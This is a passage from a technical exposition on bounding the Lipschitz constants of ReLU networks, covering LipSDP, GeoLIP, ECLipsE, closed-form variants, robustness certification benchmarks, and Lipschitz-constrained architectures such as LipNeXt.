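for all vectors Δx and Δz, with Δy = W₁Δx. For changes that really occur in the network, the right-hand side is never negative, so ‖W₂Δz‖ ≤ L‖Δx‖ and L is a valid Lipschitz bound.

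Moving everything to the left gives a quadratic function of Δx and Δz. It is never negative exactly when its matrix has no negative eigenvalues. With T = diag(t₁, …, tₙ), the condition is

0 ⪯ the matrix with block rows (L²I, −W₁ᵀT) and (−TW₁, 2T − W₂ᵀW₂).

Every entry is linear in L² and T, so minimizing L² is a semidefinite program. In a deeper network, each hidden layer adds its own inequalities and multipliers. For activations with slopes between a and b, the inequality becomes (Δzₖ − aΔyₖ)(bΔyₖ − Δzₖ) ≥ 0.

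We can solve the program by hand for the three small networks. For network A, choosing the worst Δx for each Δz leaves the condition

1/(2t₁ − 16t₁²/L²) + 16/(2t₂ − t₂²/L²) ≤ 1.

The denominators are largest at t₁ = L²/16 and t₂ = L², where they equal L²/16 and L². The condition becomes 32/L² ≤ 1, so the bound is √32 ≈ 5.66, which is the true constant. The multipliers are then 2 and 32, the same as the squared weights in the previous section.

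In networks B and C, the two neurons play symmetric roles, so a single multiplier t is enough. Write s = Δz₁ + Δz₂ and d = Δz₁ − Δz₂. For network B, the output changes by s, and the condition is

L²Δx² − 2t·d·Δx + t·d² + (t − 1)s² ≥ 0.

It holds for all values if t ≥ 1 and L² ≥ t, so the smallest bound is 1. For network C, the output changes by d, and the condition is

L²Δx² − 2t·d·Δx + (t − 1)d² + t·s² ≥ 0.

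This requires L² ≥ t²/(t − 1). The right side is smallest at t = 2, where it equals 4, so the bound is 2. LipSDP is exact for A and B, but its bound for C is twice the true constant.

### Never worse than the weighted product bound

For any Δy and Δz,

Δy² − Δz² = (Δy − Δz)² + 2Δz(Δy − Δz).

Suppose squared weights T prove the weighted product bound L, so that W₁ᵀTW₁ ⪯ L²I and W₂ᵀW₂ ⪯ T. Then L²‖Δx‖² is at least the sum of tₖΔyₖ², and ‖W₂Δz‖² is at most the sum of tₖΔzₖ². Subtracting, L²‖Δx‖² − ‖W₂Δz‖² is at least the sum of tₖ(Δyₖ² − Δzₖ²). By the identity, this sum is at least the sum of 2tₖΔzₖ(Δyₖ − Δzₖ). This is the LipSDP condition, so the same weights work as multipliers. In a deeper network, the same argument applies to each layer. LipSDP therefore never exceeds the weighted product bound, and it can be smaller because the latter discards the squares (Δyₖ − Δzₖ)².

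If we allow slopes between −1 and 1, the neuron inequality becomes Δyₖ² − Δzₖ² ≥ 0. The matrix condition then splits into the separate layer conditions above, and the program returns exactly the weighted product bound. The improvement therefore comes entirely from requiring that slopes are never negative, which holds for ReLU.

For networks with one hidden layer, the LipSDP bound never exceeds the averaged bound either. If every neuron has the same multiplier, the program uses only the sum of the neuron inequalities, which is equivalent to the averaged split Δz = ½Δy + ½e with ‖e‖ ≤ ‖Δy‖. The averaged bound holds for every such Δz, so by the S-lemma, a standard theorem about pairs of quadratic functions, LipSDP can prove the same bound with some shared multiplier t.

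With a single multiplier, LipSDP gives 10.45 for network A, slightly below the averaged bound of 11.07. The averaged bound adds the largest values of two terms, even though different input changes produce them. Separate multipliers lower the LipSDP bound to 5.66. Applying the same argument to a network with rescaled neurons shows that LipSDP is also at most the weighted averaged bound. For deeper networks, the evidence for this comparison is experimental.

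### Never below the formal constant

For any activation pattern D, whether or not an input produces it, setting Δz = DW₁Δx makes each Δzₖ either 0 or Δyₖ, so every product Δzₖ(Δyₖ − Δzₖ) is zero. The LipSDP condition then reduces to ‖W₂DW₁Δx‖ ≤ L‖Δx‖. Since this holds for every pattern, L is at least the formal global Lipschitz constant.

The program contains no biases and no information about where the inputs lie, so it cannot exclude impossible patterns.

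Restricting the inputs to a known region can tighten the bound. If every input in a region has negative x₂, the second neuron of network A is always off there, and its slope range shrinks from [0, 1] to [0, 0]. LipSDP then returns 4, the local Lipschitz constant.

### The original experiments

Fazlyab and colleagues tested LipSDP on ReLU classifiers with five hidden layers, trained on MNIST to above 97 percent accuracy. LipSDP-Neuron, the version with one multiplier per neuron, gave tighter bounds than both the averaged bound and SeqLip.

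Because their bounds were close to ‖Wₘ…W₁‖, they concluded that the bounds almost equal the true constant. But this norm is a lower bound only on the formal constant, so the experiment shows that LipSDP comes close to the formal constant of these classifiers, whose true constants may be smaller.

LipSDP-Layer, a version that needs less computation, uses one multiplier per layer. The table lists computation times for networks with one hidden layer on a 9-core processor with 16 GB of memory.

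| Hidden neurons | LipSDP-Neuron | LipSDP-Layer |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 s | 3 s |
| 1,000 | 28 s | 18 s |
| 2,000 | 201 s | 146 s |
| 3,000 | 735 s | 473 s |

Although LipSDP-Layer has fewer unknowns, it saves only about a third of the time on the larger networks because the matrix stays the same size.

To handle deep networks, Fazlyab and colleagues split them into pieces, bounded the Lipschitz constant of each piece, and multiplied the bounds. With five-layer pieces, LipSDP-Neuron took 12 minutes on a network with 500 hidden layers of 100 neurons each, and LipSDP-Layer took 4 minutes. Multiplying the bounds brings back some of the product bound's looseness because it ignores misalignment between pieces.

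### The version that was wrong

The 2019 paper also proposed a third version, LipSDP-Network, as the most accurate of all. It adds an inequality for every pair of neurons j and k:

(Δzⱼ − Δzₖ)((Δyⱼ − Δyₖ) − (Δzⱼ − Δzₖ)) ≥ 0.

The idea was that all neurons apply the same function, so two neurons give two points on the same curve, and the slope between these points is also between 0 and 1. This is correct for the values of two neurons at a single input. But the new inequality is about how their values change between two inputs, and it can fail for these changes.

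For example, suppose the input to one neuron rises from 0 to 1 while the input to another rises from −1 to 0. Both inputs change by 1, but the outputs change by 1 and 0. The left-hand side of the inequality is 1 × (0 − 1) = −1, which is negative. The published proof shifts the activation so that each neuron starts at zero. After the shift, neurons with different starting points no longer apply the same function, but the proof assumes they do.

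The resulting bound can be smaller than the true Lipschitz constant. The function σ(x) − σ(x − 1) has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The inputs to its two neurons always change by the same amount, so the pair inequality becomes −(Δz₁ − Δz₂)² ≥ 0. This forces the two neurons' outputs to change by the same amount as well. Their difference then cannot change, so the program returns a bound of 0.

Wang and colleagues report that Pauli and co-authors published a counterexample in *Training Robust Neural Networks Using Lipschitz Bounds*. The correction drops the pair inequalities and requires T to be diagonal, which leaves LipSDP-Neuron. The 2026 survey by Luo and colleagues still states the theorem with the larger set of multipliers from the 2019 paper. From here on, LipSDP means LipSDP-Neuron.

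### GeoLIP and Grothendieck's inequality

LipSDP gives an upper bound on the formal constant, but the derivation so far doesn't limit how far above the constant that bound can be. Wang and colleagues found such a limit for 2-layer networks with one output. Their method, GeoLIP, starts from the formal constant.

Let aₖ be row k of W₁ multiplied by the output weight of neuron k. The formal constant F is the length of the longest sum of any subset of these vectors. To describe a subset with signs instead of switches, write each switch as (1 + rₖ)/2, where rₖ is 1 or −1. Let a₀ be the sum of all the vectors and give it a sign r₀ too, which changes nothing because flipping all signs leaves the length unchanged. Then

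F² = the maximum of ¼‖r₀a₀ + r₁a₁ + … + rₙaₙ‖² over all choices of signs.

Multiplying this out gives terms of the form rⱼrₖ(aⱼ·aₖ). The problem is hard because each r must be 1 or −1. GeoLIP replaces each sign rₖ with a many-dimensional unit vector vₖ, and each product rⱼrₖ with the dot product vⱼ·vₖ. These dot products form a matrix with ones on the diagonal and no negative eigenvalues, and every such matrix comes from some set of unit vectors. Maximizing over these matrices is therefore a semidefinite program. Its result is never below F, because signs are unit vectors in one dimension.

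This relaxation overestimates the Lipschitz constant of a triangle's Max-Cut network, which is √2 ≈ 1.41. With vectors, we can place the three points at angles of 120 degrees to one another. Each edge then counts as ¾ cut, and the bound is √(3 × ¾) = 1.5.

Wang and colleagues prove that GeoLIP's program and LipSDP are dual, meaning that one maximizes, the other minimizes, and both reach the same value. For the triangle, LipSDP also gives 1.5.

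The size of the possible error follows from a way to turn the vectors back into signs. Draw a random plane through the origin and give each vector the sign 1 or −1 depending on its side of the plane. Nesterov proved in 1998 that, for problems of this type, the resulting value is on average at least 2/π times the value of the semidefinite program. Some choice of signs does at least as well as the average, so F² is at least 2/π times the square of the LipSDP bound. Hence

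F ≤ LipSDP bound ≤ √(π/2) F ≈ 1.253 F.

This factor comes from the little Grothendieck inequality. If changes in the input are measured in the maximum norm, the formal constant is the largest possible sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Writing these absolute values with signs adds a second set of signs, and the program multiplies signs from one set by signs from the other. Grothendieck's inequality guarantees that replacing the signs with unit vectors increases the maximum by at most a fixed factor, whatever the matrix. The exact value of this factor is unknown, but it is below 1.783.

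Better factors are unlikely. As Wang and colleagues recount, improving on √(π/2) for the underlying matrix problem is NP-hard. If the unique games conjecture holds, which is an unproved assumption in complexity theory, improving on Grothendieck's constant in the maximum norm is also NP-hard.

### Why the guarantee does not contradict the hardness results

The guarantee is relative to the formal constant, which can be much larger than the true one. For example, two identical neurons with output weights 1 and −1 compute σ(x) − σ(x) = 0. The true constant is 0, but the formal constant is 1 because it includes the pattern in which only one neuron is on. LipSDP also returns 1, and it cannot return less, because its bound does not depend on the biases and changing one bias gives σ(x) − σ(x − 1), whose true constant is 1.

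The proof that no approximation factor is achievable for the true constant uses 3-layer networks, where any such approximation would have to distinguish a constant of zero from a positive one. A method that approximates only the formal constant does not have to make this distinction, and the guarantee covers only 2-layer networks.

For 2-layer networks with no biases and only positive output weights, the two constants are equal, and LipSDP approximates the true constant to within 25.3 percent. This is consistent with the Max-Cut argument, which rules out only guarantees better than about 3 percent.

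Wang and colleagues also computed Euclidean bounds for their 2-layer MNIST networks and compared them with sampled gradients and, where feasible, the exact formal constant.

| Hidden neurons | Largest sampled gradient | Formal constant | LipSDP and GeoLIP | Product bound | Time, LipSDP | Time, GeoLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6.527 | 6.527 | 6.531 | 11.04 | 12 s | 1.2 s |
| 16 | 8.795 | 8.799 | 8.801 | 13.94 | 16 s | 1.2 s |
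| 64 | 11.90 | unknown | 12.57 | 22.50 | 64 s | 1.3 s |
| 128 | 13.03 | unknown | 15.21 | 30.97 | 216 s | 1.7 s |
| 256 | 14.61 | unknown | 18.59 | 35.72 | 758 s | 4.1 s |

On the two smallest networks, the semidefinite bound is within 0.1 percent of the formal constant, much tighter than the guarantee. At 256 neurons, it is at most 27 percent above the true constant, while the product bound is almost twice as large as the semidefinite bound. GeoLIP gives the same values as LipSDP but is over 180 times faster on the largest network. Wang and colleagues caution that running times depend heavily on the solver.

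For the network with 256 neurons, GeoLIP gives a bound of 425 in the maximum norm. This is tighter than the 521 obtained by multiplying the Euclidean bound of 18.59 by √784 = 28. LiPopt, an earlier method based on polynomial optimization, gives 1,012 and takes 45 minutes, compared with 71 seconds for GeoLIP.

GeoLIP's fast form works only for 2-layer networks. For deeper networks, Wang and colleagues extend the dual form, which resembles LipSDP. On a 7-layer network with 64 neurons per hidden layer, this extension gives an upper bound of 5,157 in under five minutes. The product bound is 14 million, and the largest sampled gradient norm is 1,169. Wang and colleagues leave open whether any approximation factor holds for deep networks.

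### Why large networks take so long

*ECLipsE* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2024) estimates how much computation LipSDP needs. For a matrix of size A and B unknowns, a standard solver takes on the order of A³ + A²B² steps. In LipSDP, the matrix size is roughly the total number of neurons, N, and there is one unknown per neuron, so the solver takes about N⁴ steps. Doubling the number of neurons therefore multiplies the work by up to 16. In the timings of Fazlyab and colleagues, going from 1,500 to 3,000 neurons multiplied the time by 9. An image classifier may have hundreds of thousands of neurons, which is far too many for LipSDP.

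Each inequality involves only two neighbouring layers, so all blocks of the matrix that link more distant layers are zero. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) uses these zeros to replace the large matrix condition with several small ones. For this pattern of zeros, the large matrix has no negative eigenvalues exactly when it is a sum of matrices that each cover two neighbouring layers and have no negative eigenvalues themselves. The new program therefore gives the same bound as LipSDP, and its speed advantage grows with depth. An optional setting links more neurons to get smaller bounds, but Xu and Sivaranjani note that it inherits the error in LipSDP-Network, so only the setting with no extra links is valid.

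LipDiff, which Wang, Hu and co-authors presented in 2024, keeps the whole problem but replaces the solver. It rewrites LipSDP as an eigenvalue problem and solves it with gradient steps on a graphics processor. Each step takes little computation, but the method may need many steps to get close to the optimum. In tests by Xu and Sivaranjani, LipDiff's bounds for deep networks were often larger than the product bound, in one case by a factor of over two million. Xu and Sivaranjani developed a competing method, however, and may not have tuned LipDiff as carefully as their own.

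### Solving one layer at a time

ECLipsE passes through the network layer by layer. For given multipliers, rescaled so that the condition starts with ‖Δx‖² instead of L²‖Δx‖², it computes

P₀ = I, Pᵢ = 2Tᵢ − TᵢWᵢPᵢ₋₁⁻¹WᵢᵀTᵢ, and finally L² = ‖WₘPₘ₋₁⁻¹Wₘᵀ‖.

If an input change Δx changes layer i by Δz, then ‖Δx‖² ≥ ΔzᵀPᵢΔz, so the matrix Pᵢ gives a lower bound on the size of the input change. As long as every Pᵢ has only positive eigenvalues, this calculation gives exactly the LipSDP bound for the chosen multipliers.

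The loss comes from choosing the multipliers one layer at a time. ECLipsE solves a small semidefinite program to choose the Tᵢ that allows the largest c with cWᵢ₊₁ᵀWᵢ₊₁ ⪯ Pᵢ, which minimizes the bound up to the next layer. With one hidden layer, the next layer is the output, so ECLipsE gives the same bound as LipSDP. In deeper networks, the best choice for the next layer may be slightly worse for the output.

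A faster version, ECLipsE-Fast, solves no semidefinite programs. It uses one multiplier per layer and sets Tᵢ to the identity divided by ‖WᵢPᵢ₋₁⁻¹Wᵢᵀ‖. For network A, this gives T₁ = I/16 and P₁ = diag(1/16, 31/256), so L² = 16 + 16 × 256/31 ≈ 148 and the bound is 12.17.

| Network | True constant | Averaged bound | ECLipsE-Fast | LipSDP-Layer | LipSDP and ECLipsE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.66 | 11.07 | 12.17 | 10.45 | 5.66 |
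| B | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

ECLipsE-Fast gives a looser bound than the averaged bound on networks A and B, but not on every network. With W₁ = diag(10, 7) and W₂ = [0 1], it gives 8.14, while the averaged bound is 8.5 and the true constant is 7.

For n hidden layers of k neurons each, LipSDP takes on the order of n⁴k⁴ operations, ECLipsE nk⁴ and ECLipsE-Fast nk³. Xu and Sivaranjani compared the methods on random networks with 80 neurons per hidden layer. They ran LipDiff on two large graphics processors and the other methods on a laptop, and gave each method at most 15 minutes. The table gives each bound as a fraction of the product bound.

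| Method | 20 layers | Time | 100 layers | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipSDP | 0.765 | 303 s | none | over 15 min |
| ECLipsE | 0.765 | 28 s | 0.557 | 157 s |
| LipSDP-Layer | 0.878 | 125 s | none | over 15 min |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 0.881 | 0.05 s | 0.751 | 0.14 s |
| LipDiff | 1.72 | 22 s | none | over 15 min |

At 20 layers, choosing the multipliers one layer at a time loosens the bound by less than half a percent, while using a single multiplier per layer loosens it by about 15 percent. ECLipsE still slows down quickly as width grows. It did not finish in 30 minutes on a network with 50 layers of 300 neurons, whereas ECLipsE-Fast took 16 seconds on one with 50 layers of 1,000 neurons. On that larger network, ECLipsE-Fast's bound was 0.91 times the product bound, so most of the improvement had disappeared.

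Xu and Sivaranjani included the averaged bound in the same tests and report that it was the tightest on small networks. Their values for it can't be right. They give 0.469 for a 2-layer network with a product bound of 1.020, but with one hidden layer the averaged bound is always at least half the product bound, which here is 0.510. A factor of 2 seems to be missing. Doubling the values makes them almost identical to those of LipSDP-Layer in every network tested, up to 20 layers. In the 2-layer example, the doubled value and the LipSDP-Layer bound are both 0.938, while LipSDP gives a tighter bound of 0.856.

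If this correction is right, the averaged bound is a fast substitute for LipSDP-Layer on these networks. Xu and Sivaranjani found that the time to compute the averaged bound rose from 0.1 seconds for 10 layers of 20 neurons to 159 seconds for 20 layers. One would expect such growth from adding up all the terms separately, but the recursion needs only 210 norms for 20 layers.

The random networks may also be unusual. With one hidden layer of 100 neurons, LipSDP's bound was only 15 percent below the product bound. It should be roughly 50 percent below for normally distributed weights centred on zero. The weights in the test were therefore probably mostly of one sign, which aligns the layers and leaves little room to improve on the product bound. This doesn't affect the speed comparisons, but LipSDP may tighten the bound more on other networks.

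### Bounds in closed form

The recursion gives a valid bound for any diagonal Tᵢ that keeps Pᵢ positive, which requires Tᵢ⁻¹ to exceed half of the matrix Γᵢ = WᵢPᵢ₋₁⁻¹Wᵢᵀ. Syed and Hu derive several formulas for Tᵢ that meet this condition without a solver.

The simplest formula multiplies the choice of ECLipsE-Fast by a number c between 0 and 2. For network A, c = 1.6 lowers the bound from 12.17 to 10.45, the lowest possible with one multiplier for the layer. ECLipsE-GC gives each neuron its own multiplier, c divided by the sum of the absolute values in the neuron's row of Γᵢ. For network A with c = 1, the multipliers are 1/16 and 1, and the bound is exactly 5.66. ECLipsE-Shift treats the diagonal of Γᵢ exactly and bounds the rest by its norm.

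No formula is best for every network, but all are fast enough that one can try each with several values of c and keep the smallest bound. On four 3-layer networks trained on MNIST, ECLipsE-Shift always gave the smallest bound, 3 to 8 percent below that of ECLipsE-Fast, while ECLipsE-GC was worse than ECLipsE-Fast on three of the four. On the random networks, ECLipsE-GC gave the smallest bounds, and it was also faster than ECLipsE-Fast because it needs no spectral norms until the last step. Row sums of absolute values lose little when most entries have the same sign, which would explain the tighter bounds if, as suspected, most weights in the random networks have the same sign.

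The two studies appear to test the same random network, with 100 layers of 100 neurons, since their ECLipsE-Fast values agree. The product bound is 95.3. ECLipsE-Fast gives 74.6 in 0.2 seconds, ECLipsE-GC gives 67.6, and ECLipsE gives 57.7 in just over three minutes. LipSDP is too slow for this network, so the smallest bound that any choice of multipliers could give is unknown.

### Other layers and activations

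The same method handles skip connections, because each inequality involves only one neuron and its input. For x − σ(x), the condition is L²Δx² − (Δx − Δz)² ≥ 2tΔz(Δx − Δz). With t = 1, it simplifies to (L² − 1)Δx² + Δz² ≥ 0, which holds for all Δx and Δz when L = 1, the exact Lipschitz constant.

A convolution is a matrix multiplication, so LipSDP also covers convolutional networks in principle. But the matrix form has one neuron for every channel at every position, so a layer with 16 channels on a 32 × 32 image has 16,384 neurons, far more than the largest single-layer network that Fazlyab and colleagues timed. Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2023) replaced the single large condition for the whole network with separate conditions for each layer, which also apply to convolutions. A local version of ECLipsE, published in 2025, computes bounds over a limited region of inputs.

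GroupSort, an activation that mixes neurons, divides them into small groups and sorts the values in each group. Swapping two values can change a neuron's output even when its own input stays the same, so the slope inequality fails. In 2024, Pauli, Havens and co-authors extended LipSDP to activations of this kind by using other quadratic constraints. Sorting a pair of values leaves their sum unchanged and never increases the distance between two vectors, so for each pair

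Δz₁ + Δz₂ = Δy₁ + Δy₂ and Δz₁² + Δz₂² ≤ Δy₁² + Δy₂².

If network B sorted its two hidden values instead of applying ReLU, its output would be x − x = 0 for every input. The product bound would still be 2, but the equation for the sum proves that the Lipschitz constant is 0.

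## What the bounds achieve in robustness verification

A Lipschitz bound that is twice the true constant halves every radius it certifies. Measuring this loss requires the exact constant, which Jordan and Dimakis computed for small networks with LipMIP, their mixed-integer program. In 2020, they used it to check the other methods available at the time.

### Bounds compared with exact values

The table gives each method's error relative to the exact local Lipschitz constant. For the MNIST networks that distinguish ones from sevens, each local region is a ball of radius 0.1 in the maximum norm. For the ten-input networks trained on artificial data, the region is the unit cube.

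| Method | Type of result | Error, digits | Time | Error, artificial data | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sampled gradient | lower bound | −42% | 0.3 s | −33% | 0.3 s |
| CLEVER | estimate | −37% | 21 s | +28% | 1.8 s |
| LipMIP | exact | 0% | 69 s | 0% | 39 s |
| Linear relaxation of LipMIP | upper bound | +39% | 0.2 s | +362% | 0.03 s |
| FastLip | upper bound | +63% | 0.002 s | +388% | 0.001 s |
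| LipSDP | upper bound | +114% | 21 s | +39% | 2.7 s |
| SeqLip | estimate | +120% | 0.02 s | +99% | 0.02 s |
| Product bound | upper bound | +213% | under 0.001 s | +997% | under 0.001 s |

CLEVER extrapolates from sampled gradients. On the digits its estimate was 37 percent too low, so a certificate based on it could be false.

On the digits, LipSDP's bound is 2.14 times the exact value, but this test puts LipSDP at a disadvantage in two ways. First, LipSDP bounds the Euclidean constant, and converting the result to the maximum norm multiplies it by √784 = 28. The conversion is exact only if all entries of the gradient have the same absolute value. If the entries resemble draws from a normal distribution, it adds about 25 percent, and if only a quarter of the pixels affect the output, it at least doubles the bound. Second, LipSDP's bound holds for all inputs, while the exact value is for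 a small ball in which many neurons never switch. The product bound has the same two disadvantages.

On the artificial data, LipSDP was the tightest of the upper bounds. The linear relaxation did much worse than on the digits, partly because far more neurons can switch on or off somewhere in the unit cube than in a small ball. The local constant over such a large region is also probably closer to the global one. Because the networks and the region changed together, the test does not show how much each of these effects contributed.

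That comparison used networks with at most 70 hidden neurons and predates several of the methods in the previous sections. In 2026, Kuang and colleagues compared three bounds on a 3-layer MNIST network with 100 neurons per hidden layer. The product bound was 26.78. ECLipsE, the semidefinite method that solves one layer at a time, lowered it to 17.88 in almost five minutes. Choosing neuron weights with a standard optimizer gave a weighted product bound of 21.94 in 31 seconds, which is more than half of ECLipsE's improvement in about a ninth of the time. The network's exact constant is unknown, but replacing the product bound with ECLipsE's bound enlarges every certified radius by 50 percent.

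### One global number or a new bound for each input

A global bound does not depend on the input, so even the exact global constant can certify a smaller radius than a local constant. At the input (1, −1) in network A, the global constant certifies a radius of 0.53, while the local constant certifies 0.75.

A global bound certifies each new input with a single forward pass. Brau and colleagues point out that the alternatives need more work per input. A verifier has to solve a new optimization problem for each one. Randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of the input and takes a majority vote of the predictions, needs many forward passes, and its guarantee holds only with high probability.

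Local methods such as FastLip, like LipMIP, first find which neurons are undecided, meaning they can switch within the region. FastLip then works backward through the network to compute lower and upper limits for every entry of the gradient, letting each undecided switch take any value between 0 and 1. In network C, the slope is a₁ + a₂, where a₁ and a₂ are the switches of the two neurons. For inputs between 0.5 and 1, the first neuron is always on and the second always off, so the bound is exactly 1. For inputs between −1 and 1, both neurons are undecided, so the bound rises to 2.

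Branch and bound tightens such a bound by splitting the region. If we split the interval from −1 to 1 at zero, both neurons are decided in each half, and the bound is 1 in both. This rules out the impossible activation pattern that none of the global methods could exclude. However, each undecided neuron may require another split, so the number of pieces can grow exponentially.

Kuang and colleagues note that bound propagation gives uninformative bounds on large regions, while the local constant over a small enough region is easy to compute. Local methods are therefore most useful when perturbations are small and the extra computation for each input is justified.

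Toby Murray compared the two approaches in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*. The global method used product bounds for the differences between class scores. The local method, DeepPoly, gives each neuron linear upper and lower limits over a box of inputs and uses these to check whether another class could score highest, without computing a Lipschitz constant. The networks had 8 to 12 hidden layers. The datasets were MNIST, CIFAR-10, Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing), and two versions of EMNIST (handwritten letters and digits). The table gives the share of test images that each method certified and the network classified correctly.

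| Dataset | Euclidean radius | Global bound | Time per image | DeepPoly | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.4% | 2 ms | 97.1% | 104 ms |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.5% | 4 ms | 49.4% | 231 ms |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 36.0% | 6 ms | 41.3% | 195 ms |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 75.4% | 4 ms | 74.5% | 163 ms |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 71.3% | 8 ms | 54.5% | 631 ms |

The global method ran on a laptop and DeepPoly on a data-centre graphics processor. DeepPoly's task was also easier, because it certified only the largest box that fits inside each ball. Even so, it did clearly worse on two datasets. Its linear bounds are also approximations, and their errors build up over many layers.

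However, the result depends on the networks' training, which had kept the product bound small and so favoured the global method. For a network trained without this control, the product bound may certify almost nothing. The global bound was still loose on CIFAR-10, where it certified 46.1 percent of the images, counting those that the network misclassified. Attacks succeeded on at least 33.4 percent, which leaves about a fifth undecided.

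### Training that tightens the bound

Training can usually reach nearly the same function with many different sets of weights, some of which have a much smaller product bound than others. Kuang and colleagues illustrate this with networks that have no activations and compute the identity. For example, diag(4, 1) followed by diag(¼, 1) returns every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product bound is 4 × 1 = 4. They prove that the product bound of such a network is 1 exactly when all singular values are equal within each matrix. Minimizing the bound while keeping the function fixed therefore makes the bound exact for these networks.

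For real networks, the training loss includes μ times the product bound. After each round of training, μ is multiplied by the ratio of the current bound to the target. For example, if the bound is 20 and the target is 10, μ doubles, so the next round puts more weight on reducing the bound.

They also replace ReLU so that each neuron outputs both cos(x) and sin(x). The slopes are −sin(x) and cos(x), and since sin² + cos² = 1, the pair changes at the same rate everywhere, so no neuron can switch off the way a ReLU neuron can.

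The pair cos(x) and sin(x) also makes biases unnecessary. For example, sin(x) + sin(x + π) is zero for every x, but its product bound is √2 × √2 = 2, because the norms of the weights do not depend on the bias π. When the function is written in terms of cos(x) and sin(x), both output weights are zero, and so is the bound.

Kuang and colleagues trained MNIST classifiers with ten target bounds between 10 and 100. Their method reached the lowest training loss for the seven largest targets, and CPL, one of the layer designs described below, did so for the three smallest. The practical benefit is less clear, because test accuracy was between 98.05 and 98.79 percent for every method and target, and the comparison did not include certified accuracy.

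A small bound is only useful if the score margins stay large. Cross-entropy, the standard training loss for classifiers, decreases as the margins grow, but training can enlarge them by multiplying the last weight matrix by 10. This also multiplies the Lipschitz constant by 10, so the certified radii stay the same. Fazlyab and colleagues therefore directly reward the certified radius, which is the smallest of the radii r₁, r₂, … certified against the rival classes.

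The minimum depends on only one rival at a time, so they replace it with a smooth version:

−(1/t) log( exp(−t r₁) + exp(−t r₂) + … ).

With radii 0.5 and 0.6 and t = 10, this gives 0.469, slightly less than the true minimum of 0.5. The result never exceeds the true minimum, and with K classes it is at most log(K − 1)/t below that minimum. All rival classes now affect the gradient, and the closest ones affect it most. The reward applies only to images that the network classifies correctly, since a large radius around a wrong answer is useless. Because these calculations use the loop-transformation bound instead of the product bound, they restrict the weights less.

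### Layers with a constant of 1

Another approach is to build every layer so that its Lipschitz constant is at most 1. The whole network's constant is then also at most 1, whatever values training gives the remaining parameters. Dividing each weight matrix by its spectral norm achieves this, but the network may then shrink differences between inputs too much. A layer may preserve lengths in one direction and shrink them in all others, leaving little of the signal after many layers.

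Orthogonal matrices avoid this problem. They are rotations and reflections, so all their singular values are 1 and they preserve the length of every vector. Misalignment between layers therefore can't loosen the product bound. The activation should preserve lengths too. ReLU doesn't, because it sets negative inputs to zero, so networks with orthogonal weights usually sort pairs of values or take absolute values instead. Averaging can't improve the bound for either of these activations, but the bound is already close to tight in these networks.

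Other designs use ReLU but combine it with a skip connection. A CPL layer, short for convex potential layer, computes

x − (2/‖W‖²) W σ(Wᵀx + b).

The layer's Jacobian is I − (2/‖W‖²) W D Wᵀ, where D is the diagonal matrix of ReLU derivatives, each 0 or 1. The eigenvalues of W D Wᵀ lie between 0 and ‖W‖², so the Jacobian's eigenvalues lie between −1 and 1, and the layer never increases the distance between two inputs. For a single neuron with W = 1 and b = 0, the layer computes x − 2σ(x) = −|x|.

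Almost-orthogonal layers (AOL) divide each column i of an ordinary weight matrix W by the square root of the sum of the absolute values in row i of WᵀW. For W = diag(4, 1), this gives the identity matrix.

Keeping large matrices exactly orthogonal during training used to be expensive. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, reduce the cost by making every training step a small rotation. In two dimensions, a rotation by an angle t is the matrix exponential

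exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + …, where A has rows (0, −t) and (t, 0).

Because each step is small, the first few terms are enough. With t = 0.01, stopping after A²/2 lengthens vectors by about one part in a billion. These errors accumulate over many steps, so the method replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the training data.

Convolutions are harder to make length-preserving. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with the edges of the image wrapped around, preserves all lengths only if its filter has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution just shifts the image and may flip its sign. Their network therefore replaces convolutions with one-pixel shifts of some channels and orthogonal matrices that mix the channels. It also takes the absolute value of some channels.

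### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius. The table compares LipNeXt with the best earlier Lipschitz-based results that Hu and colleagues list. Radii are Euclidean distances, with pixel values between 0 and 1. For CIFAR-10, every network was also trained on synthetic images.

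| Dataset | Radius | LipNeXt, ordinary accuracy | LipNeXt, certified accuracy | Best earlier certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72/255 | 92.7% | 68.6% | 67.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% | 54.5% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% | 40.7% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | 14.2% |

These radii are small. An image file stores each colour value as one of 256 levels. A radius of 36/255 allows one value to change by 36 levels, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image to change by about two thirds of a level each.

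The guarantee also lowers ordinary accuracy. The best unrestricted classifiers exceed 99 percent on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a standard ResNet50 with about 25 million parameters reaches about 76 percent, while LipNeXt reaches 57 percent with 2 billion. Training for a larger radius lowers accuracy further. Hu and colleagues trained a separate ImageNet network for radius 1, and its ordinary accuracy was 16 points lower than the network for radius 36/255 achieved.

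Much of the progress comes from using larger networks. The earlier ImageNet result at radius 1 is from a network with 51 million parameters, and LipNeXt has about 40 times as many. At radius 36/255, a network with 86 million parameters that also trained on generated images was only half a point behind LipNeXt.

Larger networks do not always have higher certified accuracy. When Hu and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 without generated images, increasing the network from 64 million to 256 million parameters raised ordinary accuracy from 81.5 to 85.0 percent but lowered certified accuracy at radius 108/255 from 45.9 to 43.3 percent. They attribute the drop to overfitting on a small dataset, and adding generated images largely solved the problem. An older AOL network trained without generated images had a higher certified accuracy at this radius, 49.0 percent, but an ordinary accuracy of only 71.6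 percent.

### Why attention has no global constant

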